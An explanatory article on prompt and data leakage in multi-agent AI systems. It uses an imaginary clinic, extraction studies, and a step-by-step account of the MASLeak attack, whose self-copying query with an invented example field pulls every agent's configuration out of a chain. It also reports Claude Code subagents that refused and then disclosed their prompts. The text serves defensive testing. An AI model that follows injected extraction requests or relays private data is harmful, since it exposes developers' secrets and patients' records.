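# How Multi-Agent AI Systems Leak Their Agents' Instructions and Private Data

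## What a multi-agent system hides, and how a single agent gives it away

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that pass text to one another to complete a task. Each agent is a language model, a program trained to continue text, to which a developer has given a role, instructions and often tools, so that it can act in several steps instead of answering once. Developers split work among agents for much the same reasons that an office splits it among people. A short list of duties is easier to follow than a long one, and each agent needs access only to the information its own job requires.

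Each agent in a multi-agent system works from text that outsiders are not supposed to see. This text includes its developer's instructions, messages from other agents that users never read, and sometimes passwords or customers' records. The agent can reveal any of it in its output. An attacker can cause this with a well-chosen question, a doctored document or an agent they control, and a carelessly designed system leaks hidden text even without an attack.

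### A clinic with four agents

Consider an imaginary clinic that answers its patients through four agents.

| Agent | Role | Tools | Private data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Talks with the patient, splits the request, combines the answers | Messages to the other three agents | The patient's message and whatever the other agents return |
| Scheduling | Offers and books appointments under the clinic's rules | Calendar | Names, times, reasons for visits |
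| Records | Answers questions about treatment | Medical records database | Diagnoses, medication, doctors' letters |
| Billing | Explains and corrects invoices | Payment system, insurer's claims service | Invoices, insurance numbers |

An agent's system prompt contains standing instructions that set its role and limits. The application puts this prompt before every message and normally hides it from users. Task instructions describe the job at hand. Tool specifications list the functions the agent may call, with their names, purposes and inputs. These three make up the agent's configuration. An orchestrator is a central agent that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their answers.

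Suppose a patient asks to move a follow-up visit and wants to know why the last invoice was so high. The orchestrator sends the first request to the scheduling agent and the second to the billing agent. The scheduling agent needs the length of the visit to pick a slot, so the orchestrator requests it from the records agent, which replies that the visit is a forty-minute wound check after surgery. The records agent also writes a note in the shared memory, which all four agents can read. The patient sees only two sentences, one giving the new time and one explaining the invoice.

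A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. The clinic's topology is a star, with the orchestrator in the middle. Other systems form a chain, a tree, or a fully connected group in which any agent can message any other. Shared memory partly bypasses the star, since the billing agent can read what the records agent wrote there without sending a message. Inter-agent messages and shared memory are the main internal channels, the routes inside the system that the user does not see.

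### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the simple formal definition from *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the application gives the model an original task, the attacker's text contains an injected task, and the injection succeeds when the model completes the injected task instead. The injected task can be anything, from writing a recipe to exporting a patient list. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat window. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content the model will read, such as a web page or a referral letter sent to the clinic. An indirect attack needs no access to the chat, and a receptionist could set it off by asking for a summary of the day's post.

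In ordinary software, a programmer can pass a name typed into a web form to a database as a value, and the database will never execute it as a command. Language models have no such separation. They receive the system prompt, the user's message and the text of the referral letter as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above text that tools return. But because models learn this ranking in training, it can fail on wording that the training did not cover. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* attributes successful injections to models' inability to respect the hierarchy perfectly.

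Better markers alone would not solve the problem, because legitimate data often contains instructions. For example, a surgeon's letter in the clinic's files may ask for a blood test in two weeks. The records agent has to pass on that request but ignore a planted line in the same letter that asks for the patient's full history, and it can only tell the two apart by their meaning.

### Extracting the prompt of one agent

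Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt or other configuration. It works on a single agent because a model can follow only the instructions in the text it processes, so the secret is present in readable language at every turn. Developers have also trained the model to be helpful with whatever text it has, and summarising or translating a confidential paragraph takes the same skill as summarising a recipe. The defence is a trained refusal. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) describes two ways around it. An attacker can use an unusual format or framing that the refusal training never covered, or can exploit the conflict between the model's helpfulness and its caution, for instance by claiming authority.

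*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) was an early measurement of this weakness. It tested attacks on eleven models from four families, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts from three collections. The attacks recovered 87.0% of the prompts approximately and 44.6% exactly from Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open model, and 94.2% approximately and 42.5% exactly from the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna 1.5. Later work also finds that the substance of a prompt is easier to extract than its exact wording.

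*PLeak* (2024) replaced handwritten queries with an automatic search. It optimises an attack query against stand-in system prompts on a model the attacker controls, and the attacker then sends the finished query to the real target. On 50 applications hosted on Poe, Quora's chatbot platform, it reconstructed 68% of the system prompts exactly. Other researchers turned to longer conversations, including a team that presented a study of leakage in multi-turn applications at EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference. Spreading the attack over several turns lets each request look innocent on its own, and the model's earlier partial answers become part of the text it continues. Zheng and colleagues report a 40% gain from multi-turn tactics over single-turn ones on defended models.

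Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the broadest check of deployed products in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. They took 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and sent each application a set of attack queries collected from public security communities, repeating every query ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked, with rates on individual platforms from 81% to 93.5%. An older study by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to extraction.

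Where they could, Yang and colleagues asked developers whether the text they had recovered was the real prompt. Otherwise, they required the same content to appear in at least seven of the ten repetitions, and two researchers then had to agree. This rules out random invention, but not quite a model that invents the same thing every time, and such models exist. Of the 41 that Zheng and colleagues questioned, eleven named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never got it right in repeated attempts. The figure of 89% is probably not far off, since the leaks contained details such as developers' phone numbers and access keys, but it rests partly on judgement.

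The same caution applies with more force to the headline result of *Just Ask*, 100% success on 41 commercial models. Zheng and colleagues built a coding agent that chooses among 28 handwritten tactics. It scores each tactic by its average success so far plus a bonus, √2 · √(ln N / n), where N counts all attempts and n the attempts with that tactic, so that it also tries less-used tactics. The team counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different tactics produced similar answers. By that standard, a single request was enough for 33 of the 41 models. Yet the team graded 68% of the extractions as containing only a basic identity and generic guidelines, and 2% as verbatim. The team also reached the models through a programming interface, where the caller ordinarily supplies the system prompt, so some models may have had little of their own to reveal.

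Tests with a known prompt are more informative. Zheng and colleagues planted prompts in four leading models and scored how closely the extracted text matched them, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Without any protection the average was 0.72, ranging from 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1 Fast. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three planted secrets, a persona name and some instruction phrases. The models kept their built-in safeguards but had no added defence, and each faced up to 500 rounds of ten attacks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each disclosed everything in one response within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to disclose all three secrets together, and never did so with the persona name or the instruction phrases. Each model also played its own attacker, so a poor result may reflect a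 weak defender or a strong attacker. The ranking therefore deserves little weight, but the finding that all three models disclosed their secrets is firmer.

Developers do try to forbid disclosure. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' sample had an instruction against it in the prompt. This says less about the value of such instructions than it seems to, since nobody could read the prompts that did not leak and count the prohibitions there. The team therefore looked inside three small open models, with 200,000 combinations of system prompt, prohibition and attack for each. They measured attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens as it produces a new one, and computed

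DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention on the prohibition and A_adv the average attention on the attacker's query. In successful attacks this ratio tended to be low from the very first token of the answer. The attacker's words lie closer to what the model is about to write, so they score slightly higher, and the softmax step, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, widens the lead. In Mistral-7B the average non-negative score was 0.62 for the attacker's tokens and 0.52 for the prohibition's. A difference of 0.1 multiplies a weight by only about 1.1, so a few tokens with much higher scores presumably do most of the work. Whether large commercial models fail in the same way is unknown.

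### What a leaked prompt is worth

Every prompt that leaked in Yang and colleagues' study contained the application's task specification and operating rules, which are enough to imitate what it does. More dangerous contents were rarer, with 5.1% revealing workflow details such as tool names and parameters, 4.7% private documents from the application's knowledge base, and 1.6%, about 17 applications, access secrets. One popular travel planner's prompt contained the key to a mapping service, which anyone who extracted the prompt could use at the developer's expense.

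A leaked prompt also helps attackers plan their next attack. If the clinic's billing agent is told to approve refunds below fifty euros without review, a fraudster who knows this can request forty-nine to avoid scrutiny. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in the coding agent Windsurf that could let attackers use leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected web-reading tool and steal configuration files.

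Some companies regard their prompts as property. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts, alleging misappropriation of trade secrets. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to gain access and of carrying out dozens of prompt injections to learn how the system worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway answered that the suit rested on speculation and aimed to thwart competition, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Pathway Medical, Inc. et al*.

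The court never decided whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence then withdrew the Pathway suit in October 2025 to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It later dropped the trade-secret claim in that case and continued with claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*. The three companies reported a settlement in principle on 15 October 2026 (Manganis, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*, 2026).

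Developers cannot be sure that American law protects their prompts as trade secrets. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) explains that the law does not protect information that others can readily ascertain by proper means, and that it expects owners to take reasonable measures to keep their secrets. If nine in ten applications reveal their prompts to a stranger, those prompts look easy to ascertain. OpenEvidence and Pathway would have fought over whether an injected question counts as a proper means.

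OWASP, a security organization that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends keeping passwords and permission rules in systems that the model does not directly access, and enforcing limits with ordinary software. OWASP adds that an attacker who never sees the prompt's exact wording can still work out many of its rules by watching how the application behaves. At least one laboratory, xAI, publishes the system prompt of its Grok model on GitHub.

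OWASP's advice works for a password, which can be moved elsewhere, but not for the instructions, because the records agent must be given its rules to follow them. In a multi-agent system, the information that can't be moved also includes every agent's role and tools, and the order in which the agents hand work to each other. A competitor who collects all of it has the product's design.

### Four sources of leakage

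The most familiar source is an outside user, who has only the chat window and sees only the final answer. Text held by the billing agent must therefore pass through the orchestrator to reach this user. MASLeak, an attack that tries to collect every agent's configuration with one query, assumes the attacker has only this access.

An attacker can plant instructions in content the agents will read, without talking to them. The attacker sends the clinic a referral letter with hidden instructions and waits for the records agent to open it. If an agent can send email or open web addresses, the data can leave that way, and the attacker doesn't need to see a reply from the clinic.

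A compromised agent is one that follows an attacker's instructions, because it was misled or because the attacker runs it. The insurer's claims service might itself be an agent under another company's control. A compromised agent sees internal messages directly, and its requests look like those of any other agent in the system. Zheng and colleagues give a mild example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose main agent delegates work to subagents. The main agent disclosed its own 6,973-token prompt when asked. The subagents at first refused to disclose theirs, but did so after the researchers told the main agent to adopt an extraction strategy, so the researchers never had to persuade the subagents themselves. Little secrecy was at stake, since others had already recovered those prompts by decompiling the published software.

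Ordinary over-sharing happens without an attacker. When asked how long a visit will take, the records agent returns the surgeon's whole letter. The orchestrator forwards the letter to the scheduling agent, and a copy stays in shared memory, where the billing agent can read it. The patient still gets a correct appointment, so a tester who reads only the final answer will find nothing wrong.

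## Listing what each agent holds and where it can travel

An assessment begins with an inventory of the secrets in the system. For each secret, the tester lists which agents hold it, which agents need it for their work, and every route by which it could leak. An agent holds a secret if the secret appears in its prompt or in a message it has received, or if the agent could fetch it with a tool or read it in shared memory.

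To find out what each agent holds and where that information can travel, the tester has to run typical requests and read the recorded messages, tool calls and memory entries. Design documents are a poor source because they describe what the developer meant the agents to share, and agents write each message afresh and often include more. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent.

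Deciding which agents need a secret takes judgement. AgentLeak is a collection of 1,000 test tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. For each task, two specialists in the field independently rated every private item from 1 (definitely not required) to 4 (definitely required), and an item counted as necessary only if both rated it at least 3. The specialists agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.75 and 0.82 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The median task had 29 private items, and the median number of necessary items was three. A clinic could ask a doctor and a receptionist to rate its own data this way.

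### The clinic's inventory

The table below covers part of the clinic's system after the careless run in which the records agent returned the surgeon's whole letter. In this scenario, a developer has also pasted the payment system's access key into the billing agent's prompt.

| Secret | Agents that hold it | Agents that need it | Routes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's prompt, with the other agents' names and duties | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Final answer, requests to the other agents, logs |
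| Refund rules, including the fifty-euro limit | Billing | Billing | Reply to the orchestrator and from there the final answer, logs |
| Payment system key | Billing | None, since the payment software can store it | Reply to the orchestrator, logs |
| Length of the visit | All four | Records, orchestrator, scheduling | Messages, shared memory, calendar entry, final answer |
| Surgeon's letter | All four | Records | Messages, shared memory, calendar entry, final answer, logs |
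| Insurance number | Billing | Billing | Claim sent to the insurer, reply to the orchestrator, stored invoice, logs |

A tester can start with the rows where more agents hold a secret than need it. Three agents have the surgeon's letter but don't need it, and the billing agent has a key that no agent needs to see. The billing agent does need the refund rules, so for that row the tester has to examine the routes by which the rules could leak.

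### Seven channels

El Yagoubi and colleagues list seven channels through which data can travel. They class two as internal, because agents use them to coordinate, and five as external, because they cross the system's boundary.

| Channel | Example in the clinic | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The two sentences the patient reads | External |
| Inter-agent messages | The orchestrator's question to the records agent, and the reply | Internal |
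| Tool inputs | The details in a claim to the insurer | External |
| Tool outputs | A whole patient file that the database returns to a query about one date | External |
| Shared memory | The note about the wound check | Internal |
| Logs | The developer's record of every prompt and reply | External |
| Stored files | A saved invoice | External |

An external channel may not be visible to the user. Logs, for example, usually go to the developer or a monitoring company. They can also contain more than any message does, since many systems record the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. If an agent mentions a diagnosis in that recorded reasoning but leaves it out of a tool call, the diagnosis is still in the log.

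What counts as internal also depends on who runs the receiving agent. If the insurer's claims service is an agent, a message to it leaves the clinic. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) describe a project in which coordinating agents had to share the conversation history with specialist agents in separately deployed services, using Agent-to-Agent (A2A), an open standard for messages between agents. An inventory should therefore name the operator of every agent that receives data.

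*AgentLeak*'s seven channels follow the parts of a typical system, but other lists are possible. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) counts any visible artefact that depends on private data, including the documents an agent retrieves and the arguments a tool repeats in its reply. This broader rule helps when a developer adds a feature. If the clinic's chat window began to show patients the sources behind each answer, the inventory would need to include the list of sources.

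### What the frameworks protect by default

Developers usually build multi-agent systems on a framework, a software library that passes messages, stores memory and runs tools. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined CrewAI, LangChain, AutoGPT and MetaGPT and found that none protected internal channels by default. In MetaGPT, every agent in a workflow could see every other agent's messages. But they tested old releases, such as CrewAI 0.83 and LangChain 0.1. Documentation from 2026 describes more controls, though most work only after a developer sets them up.

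Shared memory can give an agent information that no other agent sent it. According to CrewAI's *Memory*, when a developer turns on memory for a group of agents, every agent without its own memory shares it. The framework extracts and stores facts from the output of each task, then adds the relevant ones to an agent's prompt before its next task. The words "wound check after surgery" could therefore appear in the billing agent's prompt. A developer can limit an agent to one branch of the memory or make its access read-only. Entries can also be marked private so that only a search naming the same source finds them, but a single setting lets a search include private entries.

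Frameworks differ in which messages they pass between agents by default. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, one agent can pass the conversation to another through a handoff. The new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, also passes on the full history by default but removes system messages. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* explains that one agent's instructions can easily confuse another, a reason unrelated to secrecy.

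LangChain's *Subagents* pattern separates agents more strictly. A main agent calls the others as tools, each call starts with an empty context, and only the subagent's last message comes back. This hides the subagent's intermediate work from the main agent but doesn't limit what the last message contains, so it could still include the surgeon's whole letter. For handoffs between separate agents, the developer chooses which messages to pass. LangChain recommends passing few, since irrelevant text may confuse the receiving agent and adds to the cost.

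Automatic checks, called guardrails, mostly cover what enters a multi-agent system and what finally leaves it. In the Agents SDK, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. Tool checks run only on the functions the developer attached them to. If a clinic checked only the patient's message and the orchestrator's answer, no check would cover the records agent's reply.

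Logging tools tend to collect everything by default. The Agents SDK includes sensitive data in its traces, the records of each run, unless the developer turns this off, as shown in a code change published on GitHub (2025). Sentry, a monitoring service, collects prompts, system instructions, tool definitions and tool results by default, according to Sentry's *Data Privacy*. With these settings, a copy of every agent's configuration goes to another company without any attack. Defaults change between releases, so a tester should check the installed version rather than the current web page.

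CrewAI and LangChain now offer ways to restrict internal channels, so El Yagoubi and colleagues' claim that frameworks offer none is out of date, at least for these two. Their practical warning still applies to developers who accept the defaults.

### Which flows are legitimate

The tester also needs a way to decide which flows in the table of holders and routes are wrong. One test is data minimisation, the rule that an agent should receive only the data its task requires. The rule comes from data-protection law, including the European Union's GDPR, and the American health-privacy law HIPAA has a similar "minimum necessary" standard.

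El Yagoubi and colleagues turn the rule into something a program can check. Let V be the set of private items in a task and A the subset that the task requires. A leak occurs when

sim(v, content(C)) > τ for some item v in V but not in A, and some channel C

where sim scores how closely the text in the channel matches the item in meaning, and τ is a threshold, which they set at 0.72. The permitted set can differ between channels. An item may legitimately appear in a message between two agents and still have no place in a log or a stored file.

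Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, gives a second test. It defines privacy as information flowing in a way that suits its setting, rather than as secrecy. *Context Reasoner* (2025) describes a flow as a sender transmitting a subject's information to a recipient under a transmission principle, which is a condition such as consent or medical confidentiality. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) explains that the flow is proper only if all five elements (sender, subject, type of information, recipient and principle) fit the norms of the setting. For example, a surgeon's letter about a patient may go to the medical records under medical confidentiality, but sending the same letter to the billing agent under the same principle would break the clinic's norms.

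The two tests can give different results. Suppose a patient pays for a treatment privately and asks the clinic not to inform the insurer. If an agent files a claim anyway and sends only what the form requires, it passes the minimisation test but violates the condition under which the patient gave the information. Conversely, the records agent might send a complete file to the patient's own doctor, who asked only for the date of the last visit. Medical norms would generally accept this, but it fails the minimisation test.

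*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that people who apply contextual integrity often reduce it to minimisation or regulatory compliance, and so lose sight of roles and values. Writing down the norms is also difficult. Researchers have derived them from legislation or surveyed people about which flows seem appropriate. A formal rule still depends on how the norms are worded. Under *Context Reasoner*'s rule, a flow complies if at least one transmission principle permits it, so a loosely worded principle such as "the clinic's agents may share patient data" would permit everything in the inventory.

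A tester can reasonably apply minimisation first, because it requires knowing only the task, and then judge the remaining flows by the norms of the setting. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, similarly uses contextual integrity to judge whether an agent should share something it has technical permission to share.

Neither test works well if the only answers are "share" and "withhold". *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that facts come entangled and that strict separation is sometimes infeasible. For example, the scheduling agent can't choose a slot without learning something about the visit. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) argues that agents should have access to private data and share it at the right level of detail. In the clinic, "forty minutes" is enough for the calendar, "wound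 check" is more than it needs, and the letter is far more. The inventory should list these three versions in separate rows.

A failed test is also different from a breach. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish a policy violation, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, from a breach, in which the data reaches an unauthorised party. A violation makes a breach more likely, since the extra copy may end up in a log or reach a compromised agent. If the clinic fully trusts its agents and secures its logs, it may decide to tolerate some over-sharing, though the law may still prohibit it.

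### Why sharing adds ways to leak

Each agent that holds a secret is another place from which an attacker can get it. If four agents hold the surgeon's letter and each leaks it in 5% of attacks, an attacker who tries all four succeeds between 5% and 20% of the time. If the agents' failures were independent, the figure would be 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴). Agents that run on the same model probably have similar weaknesses, which would bring the figure closer to 5%. Some agents may also be easier for an attacker to reach, so the weakest holder matters more than the average.

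Messages also create extra copies of private data. When the orchestrator forwards the letter to the scheduling agent, the text is then in both agents' contexts and perhaps in both their logs. Deleting the original from the medical records does not delete these copies. Shared memory can also keep a copy after the task ends and supply it in a later conversation about another patient. People who review the system mostly read the final answers, so they can miss leaks inside the system. In AgentLeak's tests, 41.7% of runs leaked data in an internal channel but not in the final answer.

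A third problem is that agents tend to treat a message from another agent as a legitimate request. The request can arrive as a user message, as it does in LangChain's sample code for subagents, which gives it more authority than text from a tool. The records agent then has no reliable way to tell whether the orchestrator is asking for a diagnosis because the task requires it or because the patient talked the orchestrator into asking. Zheng and colleagues got Claude Code's subagents to disclose their prompts in this way. El Yagoubi and colleagues list 32 kinds of attack, and the largest group, with eight, exploits coordination between agents.

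Connections between agents can also let hostile text read by one agent expose private data held by another. The clinic's billing agent has no access to the medical records, but it reads replies from the insurer's claims service. If someone plants instructions in one of those replies, the billing agent may ask the orchestrator for a patient's history "to complete the claim". The orchestrator may pass the request to the records agent, and the billing agent may then include the history in its next claim. All three agents would be doing things they often have to do in ordinary work.

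The inventory can reveal such paths if the tester also marks which agents read text from outside. The tester then follows the arrows between agents and looks for a route from outside text to a secret, and on to a channel that an attacker can read. In the clinic, the orchestrator reads the patient's messages, the records agent reads referral letters, and the billing agent reads the insurer's replies. The records agent is the most exposed because it reads outside text and holds the medical files, so an attacker needs only a channel for getting the files out.

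Finally, several agents can each hold information that is harmless separately but reveals something private when combined. The scheduling agent has a patient's name and a series of four-hour appointments three weeks apart. The billing agent has a customer number and a charge for an infusion room, and the orchestrator can match customer numbers to names. Together these suggest chemotherapy, although no agent holds a diagnosis and each would pass a check of its own data. A tester who lists only stored secrets will miss this, so the inventory also needs rows for conclusions, such as "this patient has cancer", with the combinations of information that would support each one.

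### The case for splitting the work

A single agent that did all the clinic's work would have access to the medical records, the invoices and the payment key, and could leak any of them in one conversation with a stranger. Splitting the work among several agents can keep them apart. The patient talks only to the orchestrator, which has no database access, and the records agent never sees the patient's exact words unless the orchestrator passes them on. AgentLeak's results give this some support. Leaks appeared in the final answer in 27.2% of multi-agent runs, compared with 43.2% of single-agent runs, although El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that more structured prompts may explain part of the difference.

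The protection from the split depends on what the orchestrator can get from the records agent. If the records agent answers every question in full, the diagnosis is only one message further from the patient than with a single agent. The split protects more when the records agent can answer a scheduling question only with a number of minutes, and when ordinary software enforces that limit.

Each extra step can also lose or alter what an attacker is trying to steal. The billing agent's instructions reach an outside user through the billing agent's reply and then the orchestrator's rewriting, and either agent may summarise, translate or drop them. If each step had an 80% chance of preserving the text, three steps would preserve it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The 80% figure is invented, but longer routes should generally be less reliable for the attacker.

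This loss protects some secrets better than others. An access key is useless if one character changes, but a diagnosis or a refund limit survives paraphrase. Attackers can also repeat the query. If each attempt has a 51% chance of success, five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time, and the attacker could compare the answers to see which parts recur. The loss hinders only attackers who rely on the final answer. A compromised agent in the middle of the route, or anyone who can read the logs, gets the text before later steps change it.

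## Testing whether one user query can extract every agent's configuration

A user who sees only the final answer can't read the messages between agents, and anything an agent reveals along the way may not reach that answer. *MASLeak*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes an attack of the same name designed to overcome both problems. It lets an outsider recover the instructions of agents deep inside a system using only its public interface. Each agent copies the attacker's request into its message to the next agent, along with everything the agents have revealed so far. The team took the idea from computer worms, which spread by making each infected machine send out a copy of the worm.

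### What the attacker can see

The attacker sends text to the first agent and reads what the last agent returns. The attacker doesn't know which language model runs the agents, and knows only roughly what the system is for, such as writing software or answering medical questions. Each agent receives the outputs of the agents directly before it and nothing else from inside the system. In the paper's notation,

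r_i = f_i(p_i, t_i, Tool_i, I_i)

where r_i is the output of agent i, p_i its system prompt, t_i its task instructions, Tool_i its tool specifications and I_i the outputs of its direct predecessors. For the first agent, the user's query takes the place of I_i. An attacker can influence a later agent only through I_i, so the attack text has to arrive there as part of another agent's output.

The attacker wants five things: every agent's system prompt, task instructions and tools, the number of agents, and the topology.

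Wang and colleagues studied only systems whose topology the developer had fixed in advance. They left out systems in which a central agent chooses the next agent during the run, so their results don't directly cover the clinic's orchestrator. But suppose the clinic also handles written complaints with a separate, fixed chain of agents. An intake agent summarises the complaint, a review agent compares the summary with the clinic's rules, and a writing agent drafts the reply that the patient receives.

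### Why ordinary prompt extraction stops at the first agent

Suppose a patient sends this chain a request that would extract a single chatbot's prompt. The intake agent may well comply and put its instructions where the summary should be. The review agent then receives a paragraph about summarising complaints and reports that no clinic rule applies. The writing agent turns that report into a polite apology. The attack worked on the first agent, but the patient never sees its instructions, and the other two agents never received a request to reveal theirs.

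Wang and colleagues therefore split the chance of extracting something from a given agent into three factors:

P(success) = P(the request reaches the agent) × P(the agent reveals the text, if reached) × P(the text survives to the final output, if revealed)

Earlier extraction attacks tried to raise only the second factor. Because the factors multiply, a request that every agent obeys will still fail 90% of the time if revealed text reaches the output only 10% of the time.

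The request can pass from agent to agent because each agent reads the others' messages in the same stream of text as its own instructions. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the team's earlier version of the paper, gives the text that connected the agents in the tests. This text, copied from the CrewAI framework, stated that the agent belonged to a multi-agent system, described its task, and then inserted the previous agent's result. The attack worked even though the team also added a standard text, meant to help agents recognise their tools, that instructed them to avoid prompt injections.

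### What the query contains

The query has a part for each factor. To make an agent reveal its text, the query asks for the agent's name and one kind of information, such as its task instructions. The team wrote these requests by hand because automatic search methods usually need access to a model's internals. The wording seems to matter little. On an extraction scale from 0 to 1, handwritten requests averaged 0.771, requests written by a language model averaged 0.767, and a mixture of the two averaged 0.743.

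The query includes a small form with labelled fields, a little like a data section in a program, to help keep the stolen text intact as agents pass it along. Models follow a fixed layout more reliably than loose prose, so a later agent is more likely to copy the whole form than to summarise it. The layout also helps the attacker find the text in the final output.

One field of the form already contains an invented example, with the name and instructions of a fictional agent that does similar work, and the next field is blank. For the complaints chain, the example might describe an assistant that sorts patient feedback at another clinic. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and the agent can infer from the example what sort of text belongs in the blank field and how detailed it should be. The example also makes the form look like part of the agent's usual work. To write convincing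 examples, the team collected public descriptions of similar applications from app stores and documentation, then had a language model summarise them and invent matching agent configurations.

Without an example, every measure of success stayed below 0.35. One example worked better than two or three, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clutter in the message, since it also grows with each agent's answer.

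The query reaches every agent by instructing each one to copy the whole block, including this instruction, into its output. The intake agent fills in the blank field and passes the block on. The review agent receives the same request, with the intake agent's real entry next to the invented one, and adds its own entry.

A single query can reach every agent, but it requests only one kind of information, so collecting the full configuration took 8.7 queries on average.

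### A worked chain

A small calculation shows how the three factors combine. Assume that the form passes from one agent to the next intact 95% of the time, that an agent reveals its text 90% of the time when asked, and that all these events are independent. The values are invented. In the three-agent complaints chain, the chances for a single query are:

| Agent | Request arrives | Agent reveals its text | Text survives | Chance of success |
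|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Review | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Writing | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

The agent's position makes no difference. A request to an early agent arrives easily, but the answer has a long way to go, and for a late agent it is the other way round. Agent i in a chain of n agents has i − 1 hand-overs before it and n − i after it, so its chance is

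0.95^(i−1) × 0.9 × 0.95^(n−i) = 0.9 × 0.95^(n−1)

and i drops out. For six agents the result is 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.70.

The chance that one query extracts text from every agent is lower, because all of them must comply. It is 0.95² × 0.9³ ≈ 0.66 for three agents and 0.95⁵ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.41 for six. If entries are missing, an attacker can try again to get them.

Position does matter if requests and answers survive at different rates. A later agent might pass on the instruction to copy the form but shorten the entries. If the request survives each hand-over 95% of the time and an entry only 85%, the first agent in a chain of six has about a 40% chance of leaking (0.9 × 0.85⁵), while the last has about a 70% chance. A developer relying on such losses should therefore worry most about the agents near the end of the chain. In MASLeak's tests, extraction did fall gradually as systems grew from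 three agents to six.

### Rebuilding the system from the answers

The attacker finds the form in the final output by its layout and discards the invented example. The other fields should contain text from the real agents.

The team then compares the results of several queries, each with a different invented example. An agent may borrow phrases from the example or name a tool that it doesn't have. Borrowed phrases will probably change with the example, while the real instructions should stay the same, so the team counts only recurring text as extracted.

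Wang and colleagues describe this step variously as a majority vote, an intersection of the answers and a choice of the longest matching text, which can give different results. If two of three answers mention a tool, a vote would keep it but a strict intersection would drop it. Their published pseudocode also compares each answer with itself. Read literally, this would let the longest answer through without any check, because every text matches itself completely. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but anyone who reimplements the method should compare each answer only with the others. The average of 8.7 queries is also low for a vote, since spreading them evenly over the five targets, as in the pseudocode, gives fewer than two answers per target.

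Wang and colleagues match each extracted tool name to the most similar entry in a list of known tools. This corrects small errors, but it works only for public tools. A clinic's private booking function, for example, would not be on the list, and the attacker couldn't rebuild it from its description without the software behind it. The team excluded private tools for this reason.

The attacker counts the agents by counting the different names in the answers. To work out the topology, the attacker first assumes a simple chain in the order in which the entries appear. The attacker uses a separate query to ask each agent which agents came directly before it, and corrects the first guess from the answers. In the complaints chain, the review agent would name the intake agent, and the writing agent would name the review agent. If the writing agent named both, the attacker would add a direct connection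 from intake to writing. The method depends on agents having distinct names, since two agents with the same name would count as one. Distinct names are common because developers use them for routing and debugging.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Outside attackers and researchers testing someone else's product have no original prompt to compare with the one they extract. They usually check whether repeated attempts produce similar text, although a model may invent the same answer every time. Zheng and colleagues required an average similarity of at least 0.7 between attempts. They were also able to check one extracted prompt, a small sample, against the original. The prompt came from the Claude Code subagent that explores files, and it had a similarity of 0.94 to the text in the decompiled software.

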